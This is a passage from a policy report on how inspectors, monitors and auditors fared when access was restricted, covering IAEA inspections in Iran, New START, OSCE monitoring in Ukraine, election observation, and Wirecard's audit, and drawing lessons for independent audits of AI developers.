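| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, including 432.9 kg that inspectors had verified | Location and condition unknown |
| Less-enriched uranium in the form that centrifuges use | 8,599.6 kg on 13 June 2025 | Whereabouts unknown |
| Centrifuges and their parts | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | Number unknown |
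| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025, never visited | Exact location unknown |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Regular inspections | Inspected in September |

The 440.9 kg would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, by an agency measure cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. It has not said that Iran diverted any, but in November 2026 Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out diversion. Satellite pictures have shown vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran stored some of this uranium, but not what they carried.

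The older loss may be harder to repair. If inspectors return, they can look for a known quantity of uranium, though the bombing may have buried or scattered some of it. They have no such figure for the centrifuges Iran has built since 2021. The Isfahan plant also shows why early notice matters. Under the rule that Iran abandoned, a state reports a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material is due to arrive. The agency maintains that the stricter rule still binds Iran, but it learned of the plant the day before the bombing and still doesn't know its exact location.

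Iran gives reasons for restricting access that a state with nothing to hide might also give. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Mohammad Eslami, who heads its nuclear programme, argued in late November that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026). Iran also fears that inspectors' findings help its enemies. Military action has followed IAEA findings twice, and when the US State Department offered 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran suggested that this could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi, the agency's head, promised to try to protect confidential information.

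The four Western powers reject the practical argument. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes their joint statement that no current technical reason keeps inspectors out. The agency's June report partly supports them. The 2025 strikes had left 13 declared facilities untouched, but inspectors had seen none of them except those at Bushehr during the period the report covered. Damage can't explain the lack of inspections at the others, although fear of another attack might.

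The Board had a legal duty to report the non-compliance to the Security Council. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), it put this off in June and September 2025 to give Iran time. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China, which can veto action in the Council, voted against. Iranian officials said they would resume inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to Davenport and Rostampour's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

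Iran has therefore bargained with access it owes under a treaty, as it had earlier done with voluntary access. It removed cameras and ended the Cairo agreement in response to Board resolutions, so the agency risks losing access when it honestly reports adverse findings.

### New START: a pause that became a refusal

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each country could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only undeployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its front end. Covers hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention use similar protections, called managed access. Satellite images can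 be used to count silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads a missile carries.

The two countries made more than 300 inspections in nine years. In March 2020 they agreed to pause them because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume in August 2022, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt and complained that Western visa rules and flight bans kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. The US State Department told Congress in January 2023 that it could not certify Russia's compliance. A month later President Putin suspended Russia's participation and accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. It withheld its data in return.

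Russia said it would keep to the limits anyway. Without inspections or exchanges of data, the State Department could not confirm how many warheads Russia had, though it judged that any excess was probably small. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence whether it stayed within the limits after 2020.

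New START's fixed inspection quotas worked as long as both the United States and Russia wanted them. Neither side meant the pandemic pause to weaken the treaty, but it let Russia refuse inspections simply by declining to restart them. The treaty set no deadline for resuming inspections after an emergency. A deadline would at least have established when the breach began, though it might not have changed Russia's decision, since by 2022 the two countries were on opposite sides of a war.

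### South Africa: more access than the agreement required

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and took them apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it declared its nuclear material, as its safeguards agreement required, but did not mention the bombs. The declared amount of highly enriched uranium looked low to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, given what they thought the enrichment plant could have made.

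In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. His government then let the International Atomic Energy Agency go anywhere at any time, within reason, and talk to former members of the weapons programme. Inspectors visited the buildings where engineers had assembled the weapons, including some that held no nuclear material and lay outside ordinary inspection. They also watched workers fill in the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert.

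South Africa had destroyed most of its bomb designs before the inspectors came, so they could not check the technical history directly. But it had kept the enrichment plant's daily operating records from the beginning. The inspectors used these to work out how much uranium the plant had produced, and found that long stoppages explained much of the shortfall. That September the agency reported that it had found no sign of missing material or of a surviving weapons programme. No later evidence has overturned this finding.

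Iraq and South Africa both got rid of their weapons with no inspector present, but South Africa could account for its material because it had kept the records. Its government also wanted the inspectors to succeed, because it hoped to end the country's isolation. The inspectors settled the question using access that de Klerk's government allowed and could have withdrawn. The case is weak evidence of how well invited access would work with a government that still had bombs.

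### Did access follow the law or the willingness to cooperate?

Across these countries, inspectors with the strongest legal rights met some of the worst obstruction. The Security Council imposes such rights on the states it trusts least, so this pattern doesn't show that strong rights cause obstruction. Inspectors needed few rights in South Africa because it was trusted more.

It is fairer to compare one country over time, when its willingness to cooperate changed but its legal duties stayed much the same. Syria is a small example. Questions about its nuclear work had gone unresolved for fifteen years under the Assad government. Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, told the IAEA Board on Britain's behalf that the new authorities took significant steps to help resolve them after that government fell. Iraq opened up in 2002 with somewhat broader duties than it had in 1998, but the army on its border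 probably mattered more. Russia accepted New START inspections until 2020 and refused them in 2022 under the same treaty text. In each case, access changed with the government's willingness to cooperate or its fear of the consequences of refusing.

The legal basis for access made a clearer difference in Iran between 2021 and 2025. As its relations with the West worsened, Iran first cut the access it regarded as voluntary. It kept admitting inspectors to its declared enrichment plants, as the treaty required, for another four years, and stopped only after two countries bombed them. Perhaps it respected the obligation, or perhaps it thought a plain breach would invite sanctions or an attack. Either way, the agency could still state the size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile in June 2025, though it had long been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran had.

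North Korea is a counterexample. It refused an inspection request under its binding agreement within a year, but tolerated monitoring under a political deal for eight years, while it was receiving oil shipments. An audited party may be more likely to allow access in exchange for something than to honor an access right that brings it no benefit.

These cases are all well known because something dramatic happened. More than 180 states have safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and hardly any have expelled its inspectors. The agreements may be part of the reason, but most of these states have no weapons programme to hide, so their compliance is weak evidence that access rights work against a party that wants to break them.

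States can also avoid enforcement more easily than companies can. North Korea could leave the treaty on three months' notice, and Iran's friends on the Security Council could block action against it. A company can drop a contract or move some of its work abroad, but it can't so easily escape the courts where it does business. An access right may therefore hold up better against an AI developer than against a government, if someone with the power to enforce it is willing to.

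## How did restrictions affect observers in conflict zones and elections?

An observer mission is a group of outsiders, usually unarmed, whom an international organisation sends to watch a ceasefire, a conflict or an election and report what they see. A weapons inspector usually deals with one government, which controls the sites it declares, but observers in a conflict may have to deal with several authorities at once. In a war over territory, the recognised government may sign the agreement that admits them while an armed group controls the road. A foreign power may back that group and deny having any part in the war. The observers then depend on parties that never agreed to give them access. An AI auditor could have a milder version of this problem if the developer signs the access agreement but a cloud provider or a data contractor holds the records.

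### Ukraine: a guarantee that made refusals countable

On 21 March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed to send a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine. The OSCE decides by consensus among its 57 member states, which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The mandate provided for 100 civilian monitors, and up to 400 more if necessary, with "safe and secure access throughout Ukraine". It also required the mission to report any restriction on its movement. The mandate first ran for six months and later for a year at a time, and each renewal needed a request from Ukraine and the agreement of every member.

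OSCE members disagreed about whether the monitoring mission's mandate for Ukraine included Crimea. When the OSCE (2014) adopted the mandate, Ukraine, the United States and Canada attached statements that it did, and Russia attached one that it did not. Ukraine, Canada and Russia were still repeating these positions six years later, according to OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2020). The monitors never worked in Crimea. Ukraine urged them to extend their patrols there and to report any Russian refusal, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine calls on OSCE SMM to extend its monitoring to Crimea*. The mission's regular counts of restrictions covered the east of the country, so they left out Crimea, the largest area it could not enter.

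Russian-backed forces, which the OSCE called "armed formations", held parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions in eastern Ukraine. They had no say in the mandate of the OSCE's monitoring mission, but their leaders signed the Minsk agreements, the 2014 and 2015 ceasefire deals that provided for OSCE monitoring. In practice, the guards at each checkpoint decided whether a patrol got through.

OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) compares the restrictions the monitoring mission counted in each half of 2020 and sorts them into denials of access, delays, conditions such as an armed escort, and interference with equipment.

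| Eastern Ukraine, 2020 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 6,926 | 5,112 |
| Restrictions | 659 | 193 |
| Denials of access | 557 | 134 |
| Successful crossings of the front line in Donetsk region | 144 of 313 attempts | 123 of 152 attempts |
| Visits to border areas outside government control | 243 | 160 |

The mission faced 851 restrictions on its movement in 2021, according to UATV, a Ukrainian broadcaster. Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* says about 96% of them occurred in areas outside government control. In the second half of the year, the share was 93%. Ukrainian forces also bore some responsibility, since nine of the 17 shootings at the mission's drones in those months happened in areas the government held.

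Restrictions fell from 659 to 193, but the OSCE attributed much of the drop to its mission having sent many staff home because of the pandemic and run fewer patrols, especially to places where guards usually turned them back. The mission had recorded 108 restrictions at one checkpoint near the village of Verkhnoshyrokivske in the first half of the year. The armed formations then kept the checkpoint closed throughout the second half, and the mission recorded only three there, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the overall drop.

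A count of refusals therefore means little unless readers also know how often the observers tried to gain access and where they stopped trying. An AI auditor that logged only the requests a company refused would have the same problem, because it would soon learn which requests were hopeless and stop making them. The count also depends on the definition of a restriction. The figure of 193 excludes almost 300 cases in which the mission suspected that somebody had jammed its drones.

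Restrictions affected some of the mission's findings far more than others. It could still report on shelling, because it sent about as many patrols to record ceasefire violations as before. It knew much less about the border with Russia, where weapons could cross to the armed formations. In Luhansk region, guards refused access on 32 of 55 visits to border areas, and the OSCE conceded that its observations there did not amount to comprehensive and independent monitoring. Drones made up for some of this. In August 2018, one filmed trucks crossing the border at night on a dirt track with no border post. But in the second half of 2020, the mission recorded 98 cases of suspected jamming over 141 long-range flights and could not tell which side was responsible.

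Other gaps made the mission's evidence uneven. It had 19 cameras in government-held areas but only four in areas outside government control, where the authorities would not help to install more. Medical staff in those areas refused five times to give information about civilian casualties, saying they needed permission. Anyone who compared the mission's records from each side without accounting for these gaps could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which side was behaving worse.

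Even so, every refusal of access breached the mandate, and the mission's duty to report made the breaches public. An OSCE report (2021) records that on 13 December armed formations in Luhansk region stopped a patrol at 09:20, citing a lack of security guarantees, and another at 11:10, citing orders from their superiors. It lists 13 earlier reports of the same kind from that year. There is no comparable public record of the dispute between OpenAI and Apollo.

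Public criticism did not get monitors through the checkpoints. When the mission's mandate was renewed in 2020, the European Union, Britain and Canada all called for free access, but the restrictions continued. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that monitors resumed patrols in October 2021 only after a padlock and chain were removed from the gates of their hotel. In a statement relayed by TASS, the Russian state news agency, the OSCE's chair complained that restrictions were "effectively preventing" the mission's operations.

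Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The mandate of the OSCE's monitoring mission there ran out on 31 March, and because renewal needed consensus, Russia could end the mission by withholding its agreement. The OSCE (2022) announced the closure four weeks later, and its chairman said Russia's position had left no choice. By then, the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk had detained members of the mission's staff, and the OSCE reported that three were still in custody more than six months later.

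### Georgia: a mission that Russia could not close

The European Union sent a monitoring mission (EUMM) to Georgia in September 2008, after Georgia's war with Russia. The mission, which has around 200 monitors, says its mandate covers the whole country but the de facto authorities of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions, have so far kept it out. Russia recognised both regions as independent states shortly after the war. Russia's agreement with the EU that September placed the observers in the zones next to the two regions, which let Russia argue that they had no right to work inside them. As with Crimea, each side could claim that the signed agreement supported its own reading.

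Outsiders lost access because of the war. UN observers had worked in Abkhazia and OSCE monitors in South Ossetia until August 2008, and DFWatch (2026) describes international access since then as minimal. Russia blocked the renewal of the OSCE mission at the end of 2008 and vetoed an extension of the UN mission in 2009. There have been exceptions, such as in the spring of 2009, when the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee got into the Abkhaz detention sites it had asked to see. Perhaps a short visit with a narrow purpose seemed less of a challenge to the region's status than a permanent patrol.

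EU monitors can photograph a new fence from the Georgian side, or talk to a farmer after guards on the other side release him. They cannot see where the guards held him or what else is behind the fence. The mission's head told InterPressNews that this lack of access was its biggest challenge, and added that residents along the boundary feel safer because of the patrols. The patrols provide that benefit without full access, so it is not evidence about conditions on the other side.

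The two missions suggest a trade-off between access and durability. Russia has no vote in the EU, so it could not stop the Georgian mission, which has now lasted 18 years but has never worked in the breakaway regions. Russia did have a vote in the OSCE, which probably helped to get monitors into Donetsk and Luhansk for eight years, since the armed formations there relied on Moscow. That vote also allowed Russia to close the mission. Similarly, an audit scheme in which AI developers vote on the auditor's mandate might get more access to the developers but be easier for one of them to end.

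Georgia's own consent could also weaken. Kakalashvili (2026) notes in *The EU's mission contributing to stability in Georgia since 2008* that relations between the EU and Georgia have become increasingly strained. If the Georgian government asked the monitors to leave, they would lose access to the side of the boundary they can see.

### Syria: reassurance, delay and veto

In December 2011, nine months after protests against President Assad began, Syria signed an agreement with the Arab League that promised the League's observers freedom of movement. The League sent about 160 people. They relied on the government for security, and officials often went with them. After a first visit to Homs, a city the army had been shelling, the Sudanese general in charge told reporters he had seen nothing frightening. A UN official estimated that about 400 people died in the mission's first two weeks. One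 observer resigned, called the mission a farce and accused the government of staging scenes for it. The Gulf states pulled out their observers, and the League suspended the mission at the end of January 2012.

The UN then sent up to 300 unarmed observers of its own. Their experience shows how much evidence can be lost in a short delay. On 26 May 2012 they reached Houla the day after a massacre there, counted bodies and found signs of tank and artillery fire. On 7 June soldiers and civilians stopped them on the way to al-Qubeir, a village where people had been killed the day before, and somebody shot at their vehicles. When they got in a day later, they found burnt houses and blood but no bodies, and could not establish how many people had died.

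In 2013 the UN Security Council ordered Syria to give inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) immediate and unfettered access. Two years later it created a joint UN–OPCW body to determine who had used such weapons. In October 2017 that body concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, objected to the findings partly because the investigators had never visited the town, which they had judged too dangerous. Russia vetoed the body's renewal three times that autumn, the first time two days before the report came out, and the mandate lapsed in November. Critics can use a gap in access against an investigation even when the investigators did not create the gap and had other good evidence.

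In April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. OPCW inspectors reached the capital a week later. Russian forces held the town by then, and Syrian and Russian officials said it was not yet safe to enter. A UN security team that went ahead came under fire. The inspectors entered on 21 April, two weeks after the attack, and never examined the victims' bodies.

The OPCW inspectors in Douma still reached a conclusion, because gas cylinders and chemical residues last longer than bodies left in a street. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Assigning responsibility took longer because the organisation with the power to do so no longer existed. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted in June 2018 to let it name perpetrators itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian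 air force in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack. The delay in reaching the site also contributed to a dispute about tampering. Western governments feared that Russia and Syria had cleaned up the evidence, while Russia claimed that rebels had planted it.

### Elections: no guarantee, no mission

In October 2005, more than 20 organisations, including the UN Secretariat, the European Commission and the Carter Center, endorsed the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* at the UN in New York. They agreed not to send a mission unless the host country first guarantees conditions that include access to every stage of the election and everyone involved, freedom to travel around the country, and freedom to publish without interference. The host must also let each organisation choose its own observers.

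The declaration binds only the observer organisations, so a host government that refuses its terms breaks no rule but gets no mission. The organisations also agreed not to go where their presence would probably make a clearly undemocratic election look legitimate. A host that wants an endorsement therefore has something to lose by refusing, whereas checkpoint guards in Donetsk seldom had anything to lose by turning observers away.

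All OSCE states promised in 1990 to invite observers to their elections. For Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, the OSCE's Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) planned to send 80 observers for several weeks and another 420 around the voting days. Russia cited the pandemic and allowed it 50, plus ten parliamentarians from OSCE countries. In August ODIHR announced that it would not go because it could not observe the election credibly if the host decided how many observers it needed.

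ODIHR had good reason to object to a limit of 50 observers, because they could not have visited a random sample of Russia's more than 90,000 polling stations. Working in pairs, they would make 25 teams, and if each team visited ten stations they would see 250. A random sample of that size would almost certainly include some examples of a fault that affected one station in twenty. But 25 teams would have to skip most of Russia's more than 80 regions, and officials who knew where the teams were could behave well in those places. ODIHR also observes elections in dozens of countries, and other governments would have noticed if it had let Russia set the number.

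Russian voters lost an independent report by experienced outsiders, but they still had domestic evidence. Golos, a Russian monitoring group that the government had labelled a foreign agent weeks earlier, collected thousands of complaints, and the statistician Sergey Shpilkin estimated from patterns in the results that about 14 million votes for the ruling party were suspect. Hosts can usually find lenient observers to replace strict ones, and in this case observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, attended and approved of the vote.

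Observers who refuse to work under restrictions may still be invited back. ODIHR also stayed away from Russia's 2007 parliamentary election, when Russia offered 70 places and delayed visas, and from the presidential election the following March. In 2011 Russia accepted about 200 observers, still fewer than ODIHR had asked for, though it isn't clear that the earlier refusals led to the better offer. Russia did not invite ODIHR to its 2024 presidential election, but ODIHR's refusal in 2021 was probably not the main reason, since Russia was by then at war and had fallen out with most of Europe.

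Withdrawing can also fail when the host cares more about winning than about its reputation. In Peru in 2000, observers from the Organization of American States asked the electoral authority to postpone the presidential run-off so that they could check new vote-counting software. The authority refused, and the observers withdrew a few days before the vote. President Fujimori won without a real opponent and took office. He lost power that November, mainly because of a bribery scandal.

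### Whether to stay

The case for staying is strongest when partial evidence is still useful. The monitors in Ukraine mostly kept a log, so a locked gate that stopped one patrol did not make another patrol's measurement of a shell crater in a government-held town less reliable. When they left, nobody replaced them with teams on both sides of the front, and no later mission can observe the months that were missed. Civilians also lost the monitors' help in arranging local ceasefires for repairs to water and power lines.

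An election mission usually ends with an overall judgment on the vote, which the host can quote. If officials choose what the observers see, that judgment may be worthless, yet people may still believe it. The same is true of a clean report from an AI audit that the company has steered. An auditor that continues under restrictions can reasonably publish the failures it finds, but has much less reason to give a general assurance.

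How much legitimacy observers lend to the parties they monitor depends partly on what they say during the mission. The OSCE mission published the restrictions it faced alongside its findings, so its reports would have been hard to cite as proof that the armed formations had nothing to hide. The Arab League's mission chief offered reassurance in his first days, while he depended on the government for protection. His mission might have done less damage if it had said less and listed the places it could not reach.

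At some point, publishing the restrictions is no longer enough, but observers on the mission find that point hard to recognise. Each new condition looks small compared with losing the whole mission. Observers who have spent years building contacts, and whose organisation depends on the mission for money and standing, have reasons to accept one more. The 2005 declaration helps because the organisations wrote their minimum terms before any particular host had asked for an exception. ODIHR could decline the Russian offer by pointing to a standard it applied everywhere, without first proving that Russia planned to cheat.

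## What do financial auditors and bank examiners do when records are withheld?

The observers who stayed away from Russia's 2021 election were following terms that their organisations had adopted voluntarily, but financial auditors are bound by rules that require them to refuse work on bad terms. Company audit is the closest mature parallel to AI auditing because the audited company pays a private firm to check it. The rules come from the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which an international board writes and national regulators adapt.

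### Access before the audit starts

The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 210 (Revised June 2016)* (2022) is the British version of ISA 210, the standard on the terms of an audit. Before taking the job, the auditor must get management to agree to provide all the information it knows of that is relevant to the accounts, supply anything further the auditor requests, and give unrestricted access to staff. The promise to supply further information lets the auditor follow up a new suspicion. Ireland's regulator, IAASA, kept these terms in its *ISA 210 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

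If management won't agree, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it to accept. It must also decline if management proposes a limit so severe that the auditor expects to be unable to give any opinion.

The standard also bars the auditor from accepting a change to the terms without reasonable justification, which makes it harder for management to force new terms during the audit. If management insists on an unjustified change and won't let the original audit continue, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows and determine whether it has to tell the owners or a regulator.

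In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 gives auditors rights that don't depend on their contract. Under section 499, they can see the company's books at all times and demand explanations from directors, employees, British subsidiaries and anyone who holds the books, including people who have since left. Under section 500, a parent company must take reasonable steps to get information for the auditor from its foreign subsidiaries. Neither section requires anyone to disclose legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's confidential advice.

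Under section 501 of the Act (*Part 16 Audit*), anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor materially false information faces up to two years in prison. Anyone who fails to answer promptly faces only a fine, currently at most £1,000, and has a defence if a prompt answer was not reasonably practicable. A director hiding a serious fraud therefore risks a smaller penalty by staying silent than by lying. But the auditor can ask a court to order disclosure, and if the auditor does not get the information it needs, section 498 requires it to say so in its report.

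The directors also can't dismiss an auditor who asks awkward questions, because only a shareholder vote can remove one before its term ends. The auditor may put its case to the shareholders before they vote.

### A client refuses a bank letter

Suppose a manufacturer reports assets of £100 million, including £30 million in an account at a foreign bank, and the auditor wants the bank to confirm the balance. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), the auditor writes and sends the request itself, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The request can leave the amount blank, because a clerk might approve a printed figure without checking it. But a bank may be unwilling to reply without its customer's permission, and the manufacturer's finance director refuses to allow the request. He says the company is in a legal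 dispute with the bank and a letter now could upset the negotiations.

A company's managers may have a good reason for refusing to let an auditor ask a third party to confirm information. *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, gives a sensitive legal dispute as an example of a potentially acceptable reason. The auditor must look for evidence of the dispute, such as letters between the lawyers, and reconsider the risk of fraud. An unreasonable excuse may itself point to fraud. This is a form of adverse inference, but the auditor tests the excuse before drawing it.

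The auditor must also try to establish the balance another way, such as by examining the online account or going to the bank with management to ask in person. If this produces enough evidence, the auditor can still give a clean opinion and does not count the refused letter as a scope limitation.

Now suppose the finance director also refuses the visit and offers only printed statements, which he could have forged. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705 (Revised June 2016)* (2016) sets out the next steps. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells those who oversee management, usually the board or its audit committee, and reconsiders whether other evidence would be enough. If none would be, the auditor's opinion depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect.

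| Problem | Serious but confined | Serious and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If the account held only £1 million, the auditor would probably qualify its opinion, saying that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of that item. But if the £30 million does not exist, nearly a third of the company's assets are missing. The auditor must then resign if it can, or otherwise issue a disclaimer stating that it expresses no opinion on the accounts. An auditor that has almost finished its work may issue the disclaimer and then resign.

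Under the rules, the auditor must explain why it lacked the evidence and may not soften the message with wording such as "subject to". It also can't add a clean opinion on the company's stock to the same report, because that might reassure readers.

An auditor that resigns may also have to explain why to regulators. Section 522 of the Act, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Companies Act 2006*, requires an auditor that files a formal statement on leaving to send a copy to the audit authority, and makes it an offence not to. At listed companies, banks and insurers, the auditor must report anything that may lead to a qualified opinion or a refusal to give an opinion.

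None of this gets the auditor the bank's letter by itself. When it works, it works because a disclaimer harms the company. Loan agreements often require a clean opinion, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not accept accounts from listed companies if the auditor limited its opinion for lack of evidence. An AI auditor could easily adopt the same wording, but a developer that received a disclaimer would face few of the same consequences. The AI auditor would also find it harder to say how much was missing. The £30 million is 30% of the company's assets, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the importance of a missing training log.

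### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, joined the index of Germany's largest listed companies in 2018. In some countries partner companies processed payments for it, and it said that large sums from this business were in accounts run by trustees. In 2019 the Financial Times published evidence that some of the partner business was fictitious. That October, Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversaw its management, hired the audit firm KPMG to investigate.

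KPMG had a contract but not the statutory rights of Wirecard's regular auditor. It investigated for almost six months and interviewed business partners in Dubai and the Philippines. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) lists records it had not received for 2016 to 2018, including the transaction data and matching proof of payment, the partners' contracts with merchants, and the bank confirmations for the trustee accounts. Wirecard had no database of its own for at least 2016 and 2017, so KPMG needed the partners' cooperation, which it had not received. Late in the investigation, KPMG received data for December 2019, but it warned that this could not support any conclusion about the earlier years.

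Before KPMG's report came out, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. That could be literally true even if KPMG had not seen the records needed to settle the question. KPMG wrote in its report that it was "not sufficiently able to forensically trace the existence" of the transactions, as quoted in the NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*. About €1 billion of revenue was affected, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*.

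Investors mostly believed KPMG. Smith reported for Investing.com that Wirecard's shares fell by as much as 22% and that the company postponed its 2019 accounts. Wirecard argued in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenues had passed an ordinary annual audit. Readers could check this argument against KPMG's report, which Wirecard had published. The report used labels such as "TPA Partner 1" in place of the partners' names but kept the list of missing evidence.

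In June 2020 EY, Wirecard's auditor, refused to sign the company's 2019 accounts. It could not confirm €1.9 billion supposedly held in two Philippine banks, and both banks said the documents showing the money were false. Wirecard's shares lost more than 60% of their value in a day. The company admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

EY gave Wirecard clean audit opinions for about a decade. German law entitled EY to inspect the company's books and demand explanations, and made it a crime to mislead the auditor. But the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money the bank was supposed to hold, and had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate international fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred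 it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

KPMG had weaker rights than EY but reported much more clearly what it could not verify. It had the advantage that journalists had already pointed to the suspicious business and the supervisory board was under pressure to get an answer. Still, EY failed mainly by accepting weak evidence when it could have insisted on better. Stronger rights against Wirecard might not have helped KPMG much, because the partners and the foreign banks held the decisive records. The company collapsed because an auditor declined to sign its accounts without those records.

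### Chinese audit firms and the threat of a trading ban

Auditors also have to show their own records to inspectors. In 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

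For nearly two decades, China cited state secrecy and national sovereignty to keep the board from properly inspecting firms in the mainland, and firms in Hong Kong on their mainland work. A 2013 agreement let the board request documents for individual investigations but did not allow regular inspections. In 2014 an SEC judge barred the Chinese affiliates of the four largest audit networks for six months because they refused to hand over papers. The ban never took effect because the firms appealed and then settled for $500,000 each.

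In April 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, whose shares traded in New York, disclosed that staff had fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three consecutive years. In December 2021 the board formally identified more than 60 audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that it could not fully inspect. The SEC then began naming companies at risk of a ban, and by the autumn of 2022 it had named more than 150.

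Chinese regulators signed an agreement with the board in August 2022 that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. That autumn, more than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, and they found serious deficiencies in seven. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

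The timing suggests that the penalty produced the change, since the board had held the right to inspect since 2002. The board could already have struck the Chinese firms off its register, which would have stopped them from auditing companies listed in America. But it would have had to choose to do so, at a cost to American investors in those companies. The 2020 act removed that choice and put the loss on the listed companies, many of which had influence in Beijing that their auditors lacked. Congress was already considering a bill to shorten the deadline to two years, and it made that change at the end of 2022.

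The evidence isn't conclusive, because China had other reasons to compromise. Its technology shares had fallen steeply and its companies still wanted foreign capital. That August, five large state-owned companies also announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which may have put some of the most sensitive audits out of the inspectors' reach.

The right to inspect still mattered, because it determined what China had to provide to avoid the ban. Without a definition of complete access, China could have offered redacted papers or only the audits it chose, and the two sides could have argued for years about whether that was enough. American negotiators could insist on the powers that the board already used in other countries.

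### Resident bank examiners

A resident bank examiner is a government supervisor who works inside a bank for months or years. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams at the largest of them. Anthropic has cited bank examiners as a model for its embedded evaluators. Both examiners and evaluators read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff, but their powers are very different.

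An OCC examiner can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't end that access while it remains a national bank. A contractor can see only what its contract covers, and only until the contract ends. Corruptly obstructing a federal bank examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The OCC can also fine a bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives, while a contractor can only report the problem or leave.

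Other laws give bank examiners access that auditors often lack. A bank can show its examiners confidential legal advice without giving up the right to withhold it from everyone else. If it hires another company to process payments or run its computers, federal supervisors can examine that work too. A similar rule for auditors might have helped KPMG get more evidence at Wirecard, though not necessarily from Wirecard's partners abroad.

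Banks pay for their own supervision, as AI companies may pay for audits, but the OCC sets the fees and a bank can't withhold them because it dislikes a finding. A bank can try to switch supervisors, however. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for another federal agency with a reputation for leniency, and Congress later abolished that agency. The law also bars senior examiners from taking a paid job at a bank for a year after leading its supervision, to discourage them from trying to please a future employer.

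Bank examiners tell the public much less than auditors do. Their reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not publish even favorable ones. Outsiders usually learn of a problem only when the regulator issues a formal order or the bank fails. This secrecy may be tolerable when the examiner's agency can force the bank to fix problems. An embedded AI evaluator without that power needs to be able to publish its findings, because exposure is most of the pressure it can apply.

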